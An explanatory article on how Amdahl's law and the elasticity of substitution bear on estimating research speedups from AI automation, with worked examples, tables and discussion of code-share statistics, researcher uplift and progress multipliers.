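# Why the Amdahl speedup curve stays flat until research is almost fully automated

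## What is Amdahl's law, and how is it applied to automated research?

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it is sped up. It implies that the unimproved part soon limits the overall speedup. If one hour of a ten-hour job can't be shortened, the job will always take at least an hour, however fast the rest gets.

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. AI forecasters have borrowed Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster research goes once AI does half of it, or nine tenths, and people do the rest.

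### Amdahl's argument and the formula

Amdahl's law comes from a 1967 argument by Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, against some engineers' view that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would come from connecting many of them. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on data management housekeeping, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, meaning that each step waits for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might cut the share to half its size, but very probably not to a third. Cutting it to half would leave 20% of the work sequential, which limits the whole machine to five times the sequential rate. Cutting it to a third would leave about 13%, which raises the limit to seven and a half. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven, and concluded that effort spent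 on parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper contains no equations. The usual statement of the law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here S is the speedup of the whole job, f is the share of the original running time that is improved, and s is the factor by which that share gets faster. In Amdahl's setting, s is the number of processors, provided the work divides evenly among them. To derive the formula, we set the original time to 1. The unimproved part still takes 1 − f, the improved part takes f/s, and the speedup is the old total time divided by the new. As s grows without limit, f/s approaches 0 and S approaches 1/(1 − f).

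Suppose a job takes 20 hours and only 19 of them can be sped up, so f is 0.95. If those 19 hours of work are done ten times faster, the job takes 2.9 hours, a speedup of 6.9. If they are done a hundred times faster, it takes 1.19 hours, a speedup of 16.8. Infinite speed would save only another 11 minutes and bring the speedup to 20. After the hundredfold stage, an engineer would gain more by finding a way to shorten the remaining hour, since halving it would raise the speedup to 29.

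Amdahl did not think such obstacles were permanent. Engineers had overcome one after another, though it was always hard to see how they would overcome the next, because they had already dealt with the easy ones.

### The law in an AI laboratory

The formula applies to an AI laboratory if its work splits into parts that AI can do alone and parts that still need a person. The automated share, f, is the fraction of research work that AI can now do alone, and the human-only share is 1 − f. The task speedup, s, is how many times faster AI does an automated task than people did.

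*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The paper includes coding in the design stage, but the table lists it separately because so much of the automation to date is in coding. The table also adds a stage for the decisions that follow a result. The hours are for a hypothetical 100-hour project.

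| Stage | What people do | Hours before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Propose questions and rank them | 10 |
| Designing experiments | Settle what to compare, assemble the data | 15 |
| Coding | Write and debug the programs | 40 |
| Running | Spread the work over many machines, watch for failures | 10 |
| Analysing | Plot results, look for patterns, judge what they mean | 15 |
| Deciding | Choose what to pursue and what goes into the next model | 10 |

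Suppose AI does the coding and the running instantly. Then f is 0.5, and the project takes 50 hours instead of 100. If AI takes over design and analysis as well, f is 0.8 and the speedup is five. No stage is obviously impossible to automate. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

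This calculation weights each stage by the hours people spent on it before automation. Amdahl wrote less precisely of a fraction of "the computational load", which some readers took to mean instructions and others time. According to an earlier analysis quoted in *Which scaling rule applies to large Artificial Neural Networks* (Végh, 2020), the phrase caused nearly three decades of confusion, which clears up once everyone uses time.

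The same mistake is easy to make in research. A company may report that AI writes 90% of its code. If coding used to take 40 of every 100 research hours, the automated share is at most 0.36 and the speedup at most 1.56. A reader who mistook 90% for the automated share of all research might expect a speedup of ten. Counting tasks is misleading too, because nine out of ten kinds of task may take up less than a third of the hours.

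Estimates of how researchers divided their time before AI are rough. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, assumes that coding took up half of that time, about the median of the answers Kwa got by asking around.

People also keep some work inside the stages that AI has mostly taken over. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work in general, with AI agents as the processors and human judgment as the sequential part. Someone still has to specify what the code should do, check it and correct it. Liang argues that this effort grows in proportion to the task as long as the AI cannot infer what the person wants. If it takes four hours where coding used to take 40, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.56, whether we treat this as a tenfold speedup on 0.4 of the work or as 0.36 of the work becoming instant while four hours of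 coding remain.

### Automated share, researcher uplift and the progress multiplier

The automated share is two conversions away from the pace of AI progress, and public discussion often skips one or both.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of research labour, as if every researcher did everything that many times faster. It is the S in Amdahl's law when the law is applied to research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much useful work done per hour as one person.

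Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an Anthropic AI model, turns the idea into a question for a company's managers. How many times faster would your staff have to work without AI for you to be indifferent between that and having them work at their current speed with AI? Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can produce a much higher number, because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

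The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress is with AI assistance than without it. It is smaller than researcher uplift because progress also depends on compute, the processing power that laboratories use to test ideas and train models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and experiment compute as limiting each other, because good ideas and the compute to test them are of little use separately.

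Redwood Research gives a rough way to convert uplift into the speed of AI progress. It models the speed of software progress as uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, so an uplift of four with no extra compute makes software progress about 2.15 times faster. It estimates that two thirds of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from training on more compute, which faster researchers do not speed up. AI progress as a whole therefore becomes about 1.75 times faster.

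If a laboratory automated 75% of its research and the automated tasks took no time, its researcher uplift would be four and its progress multiplier would be about 1.75. The multiplier is the least certain of these figures because Redwood Research considers exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the multiplier between about 1.3 and 2.1.

Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace vary for similar reasons. Kwa estimates about 3.5, but this covers only the speed of research and development, not the contribution of larger training runs. Redwood Research includes that contribution and gets 5.3. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and gets four to nine, then raises this to perhaps ten because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

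In November 2026, METR published figures for researcher uplift and for the pace of progress that are easy to confuse because both are close to two. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, each with one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This figure measures the researcher uplift of one model over another on a single task. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the pace of progress, which by Cotra's summary was about twice that of the year before. If AI caused most of that doubling, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

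### The feedback loop and the warning it gives

Unlike a payroll program, AI can do the research that improves it. Better AI does more of this research, which produces better AI, and the cycle repeats. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers systems that might one day handle the entire cycle, from framing questions to refining new models. It examines whether the loop would outpace diminishing returns, as further improvements get harder to find. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the loop with compute held constant, so the supply of research labour rises only as the software improves.

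The curve that links automation to speed affects how much warning people get of such a loop. Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory that has automated half its research has at most doubled its researchers' output. On Redwood Research's constants, that makes AI progress about 1.3 times faster, which outsiders could easily attribute to a good year or a new data centre. Most of the acceleration would come in the last stretch of automation, when the least time remains to respond. People would get more warning if progress sped up in proportion to automation, because the change would be visible by the halfway point.

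Chan and colleagues note that institutions already take years to understand and react to a new technology, and that their pace may not rise along with AI's. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. More data may help less than one would hope, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works and the same evidence may not change either side's view. An extreme acceleration may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

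### What the law assumes

All this depends on how well a laboratory resembles Amdahl's computer. The law assumes that:

- the set of tasks is fixed, so automation changes how long they take but not what they are or how much of each the job needs;
- every task is necessary, and skipping one leaves the job unfinished;
- no task can replace another, so extra coding cannot make up for missing judgment.

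Real research departs somewhat from all of these assumptions. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift people towards checking that AI has designed and run its experiments correctly, which changes the list of tasks. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, part of the debate over the *AI 2027* scenario, defends the view that the slowest step limits the whole process, but allows that superb choices of experiment could partly compensate for slow coding.

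Kwa's arithmetic also poses a problem for the strict law. If coding took half of researchers' time and nothing could replace the other half, total code output could at most double, because further code would have no use. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Either the extra code was of some use, contrary to the strict law, or much of it was padding.

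The best-known objection to Amdahl's law is that it assumes the size of the job is fixed. John Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The three problems had sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200. The explanation is that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger job, with a finer grid or more time steps, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how much more work could be done in that time.

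With a tenfold speedup on the improvable part of the 20-hour job, its owner could keep working 20 hours, spend one on the sequential part as before, and use the other 19 for work that used to take 190. That is 191 hours of old work in 20, a speedup of 9.55, compared with Amdahl's figure of 6.9. The two laws are compatible, and Végh notes that a simple transformation turns one into the other. The sequential hour is only 1/191 of the bigger job, and putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives 9.55.

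A laboratory where coding took little time would likewise run more experiments on each idea and try ideas it would once have dropped, rather than just rerun last year's projects faster. Measured by volume of work, its speedup could come close to the task speedup, but progress might not speed up as much. Gustafson's users wanted the finer grid, whereas Liang expects AI agents to bring more routine work in the same time but little acceleration at the frontier. Kwa's examples of barely useful code at METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. How much the additional automated work helps depends on how well it can make up for scarce human judgment, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

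## Why does the speedup stay low for so long and then climb?

If AI did every automated task instantly, the speedup of a 100-hour research project would be 100 divided by the hours of work still left to humans. Each hour that AI takes over shortens the project by one hour, whether it is the first or the ninety-ninth. But an hour is 1% of a 100-hour project and half of a two-hour one, so the same saving raises the speedup far more when little human work is left.

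| Automated share (f) | Hours left of 100 | Speedup, 1/(1−f) | Speedup gained by automating one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 75 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | no limit |

The slope of the curve is the square of the speedup. When AI does a share f of the original work, research runs at 1/(1 − f) times its old pace. If AI takes over a further small share, df, it removes df/(1 − f) of the remaining time, and speed rises by about that proportion. Multiplying this proportion by the current pace gives an increase of df/(1 − f)², so the slope is 1/(1 − f)². The slope is 1 at the start, 4 when half the work is automated, 100 at 90% and 10,000 at 99%.

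Automating the first half of the work therefore raises a laboratory's speedup from 1x to 2x, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50x to 100x. But on a project that originally took 100 hours, the first step saves 50 hours and the second saves only one. Someone with a single project to finish gets nearly all the benefit early. The later speedup matters to a laboratory that starts its next project as soon as it finishes the last, because at 98% automation it can complete half a project in an hour.

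These figures are for researcher uplift, so the pace of AI progress would rise less. They are also very sensitive to small errors in f when f is high. If f is estimated at 50%, an error of two points either way puts the speedup between 1.9 and 2.1. At around 97%, the same error puts it between 20 and 100, and nobody knows to within two points how researchers used to divide their time.

### Why the bend depends on the axis

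The speedup follows the same formula at every automated share, though its graph appears to change at around 80% or 90%. The curve looks that way because every speedup above ten has to fit into the last tenth of the horizontal axis.

The curve becomes a straight line if we plot the speedup against the human-only share, 1 − f, with both axes on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Taking logarithms of S = 1/(1 − f) gives log S = −log(1 − f), so each halving of the human-only share doubles the speed, whether the share falls from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%.

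The bend also has no fixed place on the ordinary graph. Suppose a laboratory has automated 90% of its original work and now treats its tenfold pace as normal. A project that once took 100 hours of human work still needs ten. If AI takes over half of those ten hours, the pace doubles, and if it takes over nine tenths of them, the pace rises another tenfold. The laboratory's new curve has the same shape as the original, flat and then steep, with every speed multiplied by ten.

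The ordinary graph is the better guide to the future if each further percentage point of the old work takes about the same effort to automate, and in that case the steep part will arrive abruptly. If each halving of the human-only share takes about the same effort instead, the straight-line graph is the better guide.

Amdahl's law contains no dates, so how suddenly the speedup climbs over time depends on the pace of automation. A laboratory that automates ten percentage points of its original work every year would work 1.4 times as fast after three years, 2.5 times after six and ten times after nine, and would automate its last human task in the tenth year. A second laboratory that halves its human-only share every three years would reach two, four and eight times the old pace at the same dates. Its speed would grow by the same percentage every year, with no final burst. Both laboratories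 follow Amdahl's law and reach similar speeds after nine years, but people watching the first would have had much less warning of what came next.

Economic models of automated research have to include a path of this kind. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) sets the human-only share equal to A^−μ, where A is the level of AI technology and μ is a constant. A 1% improvement in the technology then shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent. If μ is 1, each doubling of A halves the human-only share, which under the strict law doubles the maximum research a fixed staff could produce. Research gets close to that maximum only if there is enough AI labour to do the automated part.

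On this path, the unautomated share never reaches zero, so AI never fully automates research. Tadepalli shows that progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough and AI labour grows fast enough. No particular level of automation, such as 90% or 99%, is required. This result assumes that μ is constant, but real tasks may not be automated so evenly.

A measure of AI capability may also be a poor guide to the rate. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR (2026) cautioned in January against assuming that a doubled time horizon means twice as much automation. An AI system that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more of someone's time. The straight line on the logarithmic graph shows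 hours of human work, which could fall by much less than half.

### Work that AI only partly speeds up

Most assistance today is uneven. AI may finish one kind of task almost at once, halve the time for another and make no difference to a third. The formula extends to this case if we list the tasks separately:

S = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the old working time spent on task i, and sᵢ is how many times faster people now do it. As in the original formula, the sum is the new total time as a fraction of the old. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines "uplift on old tasks" the same way, as the time the old tasks used to take divided by the time they take with AI.

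Suppose AI makes 30% of the work ten times faster and 40% of it twice as fast, and leaves the other 30% alone. The three parts now take 0.03, 0.20 and 0.30 of the original time, which add up to 0.53, so the speedup is about 1.9. Averaging the three task speedups by their shares would give 4.1, which is far too high. AI helps with 70% of the work, but the speedup is the same as if it had done 47% instantly and left the rest untouched.

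By the same formula, speeding up the untouched 30% of the work would help more than further speeding up the first 30%. Doubling the speed of the untouched part would raise the overall speedup from 1.9 to 2.6, because that part now takes up well over half of the working time. Making the first 30% instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only to 2.0.

The hard part is measuring the task speedups. METR says this requires counting all the time a person spends on an assisted task, whether writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output or writing code by hand. If a four-hour job now takes the AI three minutes and its user an hour, the task speedup is four.

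METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during January 2026. A language model judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures probably overstate the total gain because the transcripts leave out work done without the agent. If tasks that took up a third of someone's week became 13 times faster and nothing else changed, that person's overall speedup would be only 1.4 times.

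### Misreading the share of code as the share of research

Companies seldom publish how much of the working time tasks took before AI has since been taken over by it. They do publish the share of code that AI writes, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Nolan reported in January 2026 (*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*) that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. This does not mean that f = 1 for Cherny's team, because the team would then be infinitely fast.

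The share of code written by AI leaves out the rest of research, and it also depends on which code the company counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, counting lines merged into the company's codebase. The figure of 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have given includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, estimated that AI then wrote about half of the merged lines but perhaps close to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once.

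Extra code can raise AI's share of the code without saving anyone time. If engineers still write 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI adds 9,000 lines of charts and one-off scripts that nobody would have written before, AI writes 90% of the code but has automated none of the old work.

For this reason Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. A commenter on the post doubted this because good companies review code before they merge it, so if AI had written 90% of the merged code, less than a fourfold gain would be surprising. A fourfold speedup means the work takes a quarter of the old hours. If AI has taken over 90% of the coding and nothing else, that requires coding to have filled at least 83% of the engineers' time. If coding took half their time, as Kwa assumes for researchers, the speedup would be 1.8. The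 commenter could still be right if AI also helps a good deal outside coding, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

Even that calculation is generous, because it treats all the work on AI-written code as automated. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew, and describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that teams had become roughly ten times as productive, according to *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That happens to be the speedup f = 0.9 would give. But Amodei also said that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who instead review, supervise and solve the complex problems. The hours they spend on this belong in the human-only share when the work supports projects of the old kind.

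### Misreading today's working time as the old working time

The weights in the formula are the shares of time people spent on each task before AI. Today's timesheets are easier to get, but AI has already changed how people divide their time.

Suppose coding took 50 hours of a 100-hour project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 55 hours, a speedup of 1.8, and coding takes 5 of those hours, or 9%. Someone who used that 9% as f, with a task speedup of ten, would calculate an overall speedup of 1.09. If AI cut coding time to zero, coding would make up 0% of the remaining hours, and AI would appear to have automated nothing.

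Today's share does show how much there is left to gain. Removing the last five hours of coding would cut the project from 55 hours to 50, making it another 1.1 times faster. Because better coding tools will not help much more, a laboratory could wrongly conclude that they never helped much.

If people still do the same mix of work, we can calculate the past speedup from how they spend their time today. Let q be the share of today's time spent on the assisted task. Without AI, that task would take s times as long, so the speedup is (1 − q) + qs. For the coding example this gives 0.91 + 0.91, or 1.8, as it should. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows how much it matters whether the time share is measured before or after the speedup. Under the strict law, a fivefold speedup on tasks that used to take 10% of someone's time raises output by 8.7%. If the tasks take 10%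 of the time today, the gain is 40%, because they must have taken 36% before.

Researchers may have shifted much of their time from coding to other work. Kwa calculates how they would divide their time to be most productive, assuming extra code can partly make up for other work. To merge eight times as much code, as Anthropic's contributors do, they might have cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. If code is a poorer replacement for other work, the share falls to 3.5%, which Kwa considers implausibly low.

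The correction fails, and the error changes direction, once people use AI for things they did not do before. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who used to write four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the old day's work now takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33. But the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task and now produces eight code changes. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, which suggests a speedup of 1.5. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the value of the work rises by a factor between 1.33 and 1.5.

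The two figures are close in that example, but they can be much further apart. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by today's tasks, this is 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a speedup of two. If Cunningham did no literature reviews before, they took up none of the old working time, and the speedup on old tasks is exactly one. The value of the reviews depends on whether they can replace other work Cunningham would have done. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long AI-assisted software work would have taken engineers without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

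## What changes when researchers shift their effort and tasks can partly replace each other?

The formula 1/(1 − f) assumes that staff whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Suppose a laboratory has 50 people who write code and 50 who analyse results, and every project needs equal amounts of both. AI then takes over the coding and does it instantly. The formula gives a speedup of two, but unless the programmers become analysts, the laboratory can still handle only as many projects a month as before.

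If researchers cannot switch tasks and every project needs every task, the speedup is one, whatever share of the tasks is automated. Each project finishes sooner because it no longer waits for code, but the laboratory does not finish more projects in a given period.

When one researcher does every stage of a project, an hour saved on coding goes straight into analysis. Specialists may need retraining to switch tasks. If people who switch are only e times as productive as those already doing the work, automating a fraction f of the work gives a speedup of 1 + e·f/(1 − f). For e = 0.5, automating half the work gives a speedup of 1.5 rather than 2, and automating 90% gives 5.5 rather than 10.

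People at Anthropic do move to different work. In October 2026, the company published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in any given month of 2026 than in 2025. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website. It handed this work to AI in the spring and now writes prompts and tests for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

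Some of the shift in effort happens through hiring. The junior share of new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy.

It is less clear how productive people are after a move. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Someone who moves to an unfamiliar subject has less experience to draw on and may therefore also get less out of AI.

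### Using the time to do better work

Researchers can also use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this case. In the model, a product's value is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one bad task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over a task, the worker divides a fixed amount of time among fewer tasks.

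Suppose the value of a study is the quality of its code times the quality of its analysis, and each quality is proportional to the time spent on it. A researcher who spends half their time on each can spend twice as long on the analysis if AI writes the code. If the AI's code is equally good, the study is worth twice as much. Amdahl's law gives the same factor of two, though here the laboratory produces no more studies. If the AI's code is only half as good, the study is worth the same as before, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. Amdahl's law would still give a speedup of two because it has no term for quality.

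In this model, automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may gain most by automating several tasks together, so adoption can jump even when machines improve smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper on Stanford's Digital Economy site, gives another reason for a slow start. It assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. For instance, a researcher who plots data by hand may notice the mislabelled batch that explains a strange result. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more.

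Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) also find in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that gains need not be proportional to improvements in AI. In their model, AI can execute consecutive steps as one chain. If AI can already do steps one to four and six to nine of a job, learning step five joins the two chains into one, which may save more human effort than step five used to take.

All three papers are about work in general rather than AI research. If the mechanisms they describe are strong in a laboratory, the early part of the curve is even flatter than Amdahl's law implies.

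### When one task can partly replace another

Substitution between tasks has the opposite effect. Amdahl's law treats tasks like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes can't make up for a missing right one. Butter and margarine are at the other extreme, since either can largely replace the other. Most things are somewhere in between, as with potatoes and meat in a stew. Extra potatoes can replace some of the meat, but each additional potato replaces less.

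Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one thing becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. σ is zero for left and right shoes and high for butter and margarine. For research tasks, the time a task takes is used in place of a price.

If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, their uplift is:

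u = [(1 − f) + f·s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here u is researcher uplift, and f and s mean the same as in Amdahl's formula. When σ = 0, s^(σ−1) becomes 1/s and the outer exponent becomes −1, which gives Amdahl's law. The outer exponent is undefined at σ = 1 because its denominator is zero, but the formula approaches s^f as σ approaches 1.

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster. If σ is 0.5, the researcher produces twice as much code as before for each unit of other work, because 4^0.5 = 2. Twice the code at four times the speed takes half the time, so the researcher spends one hour coding for every two hours of other work. Coding falls from half of the week to a third, and the uplift is 1.78. Under Amdahl's law, coding would fall to a fifth of the week and the uplift would be 1.6.

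If σ is below one, the term containing the task speedup s disappears as s grows without limit, and the uplift approaches a ceiling of (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ)). Tadepalli derives the same ceiling for a fixed staff with unlimited AI labour.

| Automated share (f) | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | about 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | about 35 |
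| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |

The ceiling is the product of two gains. Moving people to the remaining tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − f), as before. Using plentiful automated work in place of some human work multiplies it by a further (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With half the work automated and σ = 0.5, each gain doubles output, so the ceiling is a factor of four. If people could not move, substitution alone would still double output.

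Modest substitutability therefore raises the early part of the curve. Under the strict law, the ceiling on a laboratory's speedup reaches ten when 90% of its research is automated. It reaches ten at 68% if σ is 0.5, and at 59% if σ is 0.61. With Redwood Research's constants, a laboratory at the halfway point could make AI progress about 1.75 or 2.1 times faster for those two values of σ, instead of 1.3 times, and outsiders would have a better chance of noticing the larger speedup.

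The late part of the curve is higher too. Each halving of the human-only share doubles the maximum speedup under the strict Amdahl law, quadruples it at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it by almost six at σ = 0.61. The curve still bends upwards, but it starts to climb earlier.

These uplifts are upper limits, because real AI labour is finite. If half the work becomes ten times faster instead of instantaneous, the uplift is 1.8 under the strict form of Amdahl's law, 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and 2.5 at σ = 0.61. Substitution helps most when automated work is so abundant that people can use it wastefully.

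Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, rather than from a measurement of AI research, and allows a range from zero to 0.83. Other growth models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. The choice matters a great deal, because at 0.83 the speedup ceiling with half the work automated is about 59.

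### How choosing better can make up for a slow step

Choosing better ideas to test can partly replace running more experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 20 large experiments a month, and one in 20 of the ideas it tests works. It finds one improvement a month. If AI helped it rank ideas so well that one in four of those it tested worked, it would find five a month with the same compute, even though no experiment ran faster.

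The laboratory could also try each idea on a small model first, or stop failing runs early. Conversely, a laboratory short of people with good judgment could use AI to code and test all its ideas on small models, instead of asking an expert to pick the best.

Choosing experiments better helps only until every large experiment succeeds. At that point the laboratory finds 20 improvements a month, and better ranking cannot raise that number. Results from small experiments may also be misleading, because some methods work only on small models.

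*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could estimate σ from how far the companies shifted towards compute.

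Their two versions of the calculation give very different estimates of σ. If research depends on raw compute, σ is about 2.6, and labour and compute replace each other easily. If it depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ is about −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in Amdahl's case. As the largest models grew, each of these experiments needed more compute, and the price of an experiment rose faster than wages.

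We can't tell from these data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

This σ affects how much an uplift speeds up AI progress, but not the size of the uplift. Redwood Research's conversion, uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, corresponds to σ = 1. If the true σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of software progress, however productive researchers become.

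### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor to estimate how well code can replace other research work. Under the strict form of Amdahl's law, code per contributor could at most double if coding was half the job and people used their time well.

Kwa assumes that:

- coding took half of researchers' time before AI;
- AI does not help with the other half;
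- a line of new code is worth as much as an old one under the same conditions;
- researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done.

The simplest version sets σ to one. People then keep spending half their time on coding, and research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83.

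Other values of σ give nearly the same answer, which is surprising given how much σ changes the ceiling. If code is a poor replacement for other work, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. It would then take up little of their week and leave more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they would shift hours into coding, so a smaller speedup per hour would be enough to produce eight times the code. Kwa's assumptions give these combinations:

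| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Coding's share of time now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | about 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | about 5 | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa thinks coding has probably become less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of contributors' time. If so, σ is above 0.5. Time records from Anthropic would narrow the range for σ further.

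The argument depends heavily on people using their time well. Someone sure that code cannot replace judgment could accept all of Anthropic's figures and conclude that its staff write too much code. Kwa allows that they might, either because coding with AI is more fun or because they overestimate how much it helps. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with the tools, which is less likely at Anthropic.

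AI may also write more lines of code than a person would for the same function. In the METR trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the simplest version of the model then gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it then more than tripled in two quarters.

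Much of the code may be barely useful. The model already accounts for some of this, because each further line adds less when σ is low, but people may write more barely useful code than the model predicts. AI may also speed up low-stakes code far more than the code that matters. When Kwa adds this effect to the middle value for wordiness, the uplift is around two.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, gives these objections more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's contributors produce only around 2.5 times as much useful code as before. In the simplest version of the model, that gives an uplift of about 1.6.

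*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026) summarises, in Korean, some evidence on code quality from Anthropic's workforce study. The study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed both at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the extra code is simply bad, but it does not show that the code is useful, since people have little reason to delete a working tool that nobody needs.

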